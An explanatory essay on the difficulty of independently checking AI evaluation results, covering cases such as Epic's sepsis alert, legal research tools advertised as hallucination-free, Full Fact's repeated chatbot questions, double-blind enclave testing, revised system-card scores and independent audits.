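To repeat a developer's test, an outsider needs the same questions, the same model and the same settings. Developers often keep the questions private. They replace models every few months, and an app may switch to a new version without telling its users. They also rarely disclose all the settings. *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, a guide from EvalEval, a group that collects published test results, estimates that only about 3 percent of the scores in the group's collection come with complete documentation of the setup.

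If any of the three is missing, a developer can dismiss a bad result. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions an earlier trial in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. OpenAI objected that the charity had used a developer interface, which differs from the consumer version of ChatGPT. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that Gemini's website debunked the same claims when the company tried them. Google's retest came later, so it can't show how the website would have answered during the trial. Full Fact can't show this either, because it doesn't know which version of a chatbot people get in an app.

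Outsiders can also write their own test and run it on the product that customers use. This can show whether customers get what the developer promised, though not whether the developer reported its own result correctly.

### A sepsis alert and "hallucination-free" legal research

Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, sold many American hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's warnings with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported that its risk scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan the AUROC was 0.63. The model flagged 18 percent of all stays, but only 12 percent of those flags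 were right, and it missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis.

A later Michigan study suggests how the same alert can look good in one test and bad in another. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) got an AUROC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the definition of sepsis. When they also left out predictions made after doctors had begun to act on their suspicions, the model did no better than chance. Hospitals need the lower figures, because a warning is of little use to a doctor who has already started treatment.

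Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to the medical news site STAT. This training may well make the alert more accurate, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model. No single published figure describes them all, so each hospital has to check its own version.

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations in its legal research tool, and Thomson Reuters said its tools avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted legal content. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the companies' tools on just over 200 legal questions. They counted a response as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 percent of the questions, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool on 33 percent, and GPT-4, which had no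 legal database to search, on 43 percent. The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but far more than their advertising implied.

LexisNexis replied that its promise covered only the linked citations, which led to real documents. A lawyer could still click on a real case and find that it didn't support the answer. Thomson Reuters replied that it had measured an accuracy of about 90 percent in internal tests based on how customers used the product. The researchers' error rates probably do overstate how often lawyers met errors, because they had included questions with false premises and other traps. But Thomson Reuters didn't publish enough about its own test for anyone to check the 90 percent.

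The researchers also depended on Thomson Reuters for access. The company at first refused to let them use its Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered another Thomson Reuters product. The company gave them access only after that version came out.

Access was still a problem in October 2025, when the testing company Vals AI compared three specialist legal research tools and ChatGPT with human lawyers. The four AI systems scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters didn't take part, so customers of the two biggest suppliers couldn't see how the tools they used compared.

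### Full Fact's daily questions

Anyone can use a public chatbot, so testers depend less on the developer's consent. In 2026 Full Fact's fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, names the five chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. For the first phase, staff marked the repeated responses to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were simple and factual, and others covered contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

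| Criterion | What a good response does | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Makes accurate claims and represents the evidence correctly | Accurate on many questions, but several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere |
| Transparency | Admits uncertainty, cites good sources, separates fact from opinion | Uneven about attributing claims to sources |
| Timeliness | Uses current information and recognises when it may be out of date | Sometimes presented old policies or figures as current |
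| Consistency | Gives the same answer on different days and to different wordings | A handful of clear failures, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer |
| Civic responsibility | Is balanced and doesn't spread misinformation | No chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions |

Local testers can catch mistakes like those about the UK's four nations. A general test of factual knowledge is unlikely to cover whether a rule applies in Scotland as well as England, but someone in Glasgow who follows the wrong rule could lose money or the chance to vote.

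Daily repetition is useful for measuring consistency. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in ten, a tester who asks once will probably miss the problem, while one who asks every day for ten weeks will see about seven wrong answers. But 22 questions is a small sample. A chatbot that got 20 of them right would have an accuracy of 91 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 72 to 97 percent, and a rival with 17 right could easily be just as good. Full Fact also chose the questions for their public importance instead of sampling them from what people ask. The results are therefore better evidence about the kinds of mistakes chatbots make than about how often users will meet them or which chatbot makes the fewest.

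A larger test still depends on the accuracy of its reference answers. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit that collected 12,600 responses from six chatbots to questions about the news, an average of 2,100 each. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. A BBC Hindi article gave 7 percent. One model found an English-language industry website that gave 10 to 12 percent and answered 10, which the auditors counted as an error. The answer contradicted the article, but whether it was factually wrong depends on which source was right.

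The chatbots also used different sources. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its responses, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Stanford HAI attributes this mainly to differences in how the companies deal with publishers' rules and licences. A test that uses BBC articles as its answer key may therefore partly measure which chatbots can read the BBC.

Full Fact publishes its questions and the models' answers in an appendix, so a reader who disagrees with a verdict can check the model's answer. But developers can also train their next models on the questions. Questions whose answers change over time are harder to exploit this way because memorised answers go out of date, but Full Fact will still need new questions.

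### Testing a model without revealing the questions

A tester who wants to keep the questions secret still has to send them in readable form to a company's computers to test its model over the internet. The company can promise not to record them, but the tester can't verify that it kept its promise, and the questions could end up in training data by accident. The tester could instead ask for a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but developers almost always refuse because anyone who stole the weights could run the model.

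In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a way around this in Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The test runs in a "secure enclave", a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Each chip uses secret numbers installed at the factory to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprint with that of software they have already inspected.

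Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the pilot, describe seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The tester gathers the questions and the code for the test.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a cloud company's computers, and pays for it. This gives that party no special power except to switch the enclave off.
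3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and check that it is running the software they expect.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to work with.
5. Both upload the real model, questions and code over encrypted connections.
6. Each reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret parts, but a program checks that those parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out of the enclave.
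7. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they chose in advance.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, without seeing its weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses. OpenMined is the non-profit that wrote the software for managing the exchange. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), also a non-profit, used prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. In an earlier trial, in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI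 Safety Institute used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

Trask and colleagues don't report how Gemini scored, so the pilot's findings are about the method. They put the extra computation at less than 5 percent. Legal agreements and code review took most of the effort, which matters if testers want to repeat a test for every new model. Both tests were about harmful content, but testers could use the same process for factual questions or to measure calibration.

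If the protections work, the developer can't train its next model on the questions, so the tester can use them again. The tester also knows how many times the test ran, because both parties must approve every run. That would help against a practice Trask and colleagues mention, where a developer tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best result.

The protections require the tester to trust that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't work together to break the encryption. In the pilot, Google owned the model and the cloud computers and ran the service that verified the enclave's signature. Some of the code for running Gemini used Google's proprietary functions, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it and the automatic check couldn't cover it, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its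 public source code to confirm that the two match. AVERI's questions were probably much safer than if it had sent them to Google in the normal way, but AVERI still had to trust the company it was testing.

Even a perfect enclave wouldn't guarantee a useful figure. The fingerprint identifies the software, but the process as described doesn't show that the uploaded model is the one customers use. Meta was accused of this kind of mismatch over Llama 4. Readers also can't judge whether secret questions are representative or whether the tester marked the responses properly.

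The largest current models are also too big for the single graphics processor used in the pilot. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to many linked machines.

### Corrections and missing details

A figure can change after publication, and outsiders need to know when and why. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on the HealthBench health conversations. In the change log at the top of the system card, OpenAI attributes the revision to "a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations", and a dated note appears above the table. This disclosure is much better than the unexplained changes that Fortune found in the launch post.

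However, neither the log nor the note includes the old scores or an explanation of what was misconfigured. In the revised table, Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.2 points on the version for clinicians. A hospital that relied on the original table can't tell from the current one whether that lead was previously larger, smaller or absent. Other developers can't check whether they made the same mistake.

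OpenAI handled a change to its alignment tests better, keeping the original results in the main text and putting Astra's results on the updated tests in an appendix, so readers can see both. The card also has a general warning that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those published at launch. An outsider who gets a different score for GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore have found an error or just tested another version.

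Evaluation Cards, the project behind the 3 percent estimate, keeps a separate record that developers can't quietly rewrite. It collects scores from published documents and links each one to its source and to a dated snapshot of the collection. If a score is wrong, the correction appears in a later snapshot and the earlier one stays unchanged. Evaluation Cards also shows what developers didn't report. The similarly named EvalCards, a disclosure form from 2025, was a proposal for what they should report.

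Each model's page has a "documented" percentage, which is the share of details the developer disclosed. In the guide's example, it is 36 percent (14 of 39). The page also separates the developer's own results from independent ones, and warns readers when two scores on the same test used different questions or units. EvalEval doesn't estimate missing details. It treats each one as a claim the developer deliberately chose not to make, which is unfair when the developer simply forgot, but gives developers a reason to fill the gaps.

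A high percentage of disclosed details shows only that an outsider could try to repeat the test. A developer could score 100% by disclosing all 39 details of an easy, unrepresentative test, while a careful hospital study would score lower for omitting its software version. The percentage is therefore useful for finding scores that nobody can check, but it is a poor basis for buyers to rank models.

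### Independent audits

Outsiders who have only the finished product cannot check some facts. An auditor with access to the company could draw a random sample of production traffic, count how many times the developer ran a test before publishing a score, and confirm that the tested model was the one on sale.

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 cover severe risks. An auditor may have to look at accuracy where a safety claim depends on it, for example if a developer relies on an AI monitor to detect dangerous behaviour. But the audits normally won't cover a chatbot's everyday hallucination rate or the calibration of its stated confidence. Most specialised products, such as sepsis alerts and legal research tools, will normally fall outside them too, unless their makers also develop frontier models.

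The value of an audit also depends on how much the auditor can see. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a news item on the founding of AVERI, reported that no standards existed for auditing AI safety and security. AVERI has proposed several levels of assurance, from limited to very high, with more access and a more thorough assessment at each higher level. Without such levels, a developer that let an auditor read a few documents could advertise an "independent audit" just as truthfully as one that opened its systems.

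Full Fact cites a BBC interview in which the head of Microsoft AI said there was now broad agreement that AI companies should submit to independent auditors who are not embedded in the companies. But even auditors at a separate firm will have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them, just as credit rating agencies do with the companies that pay for their ratings.
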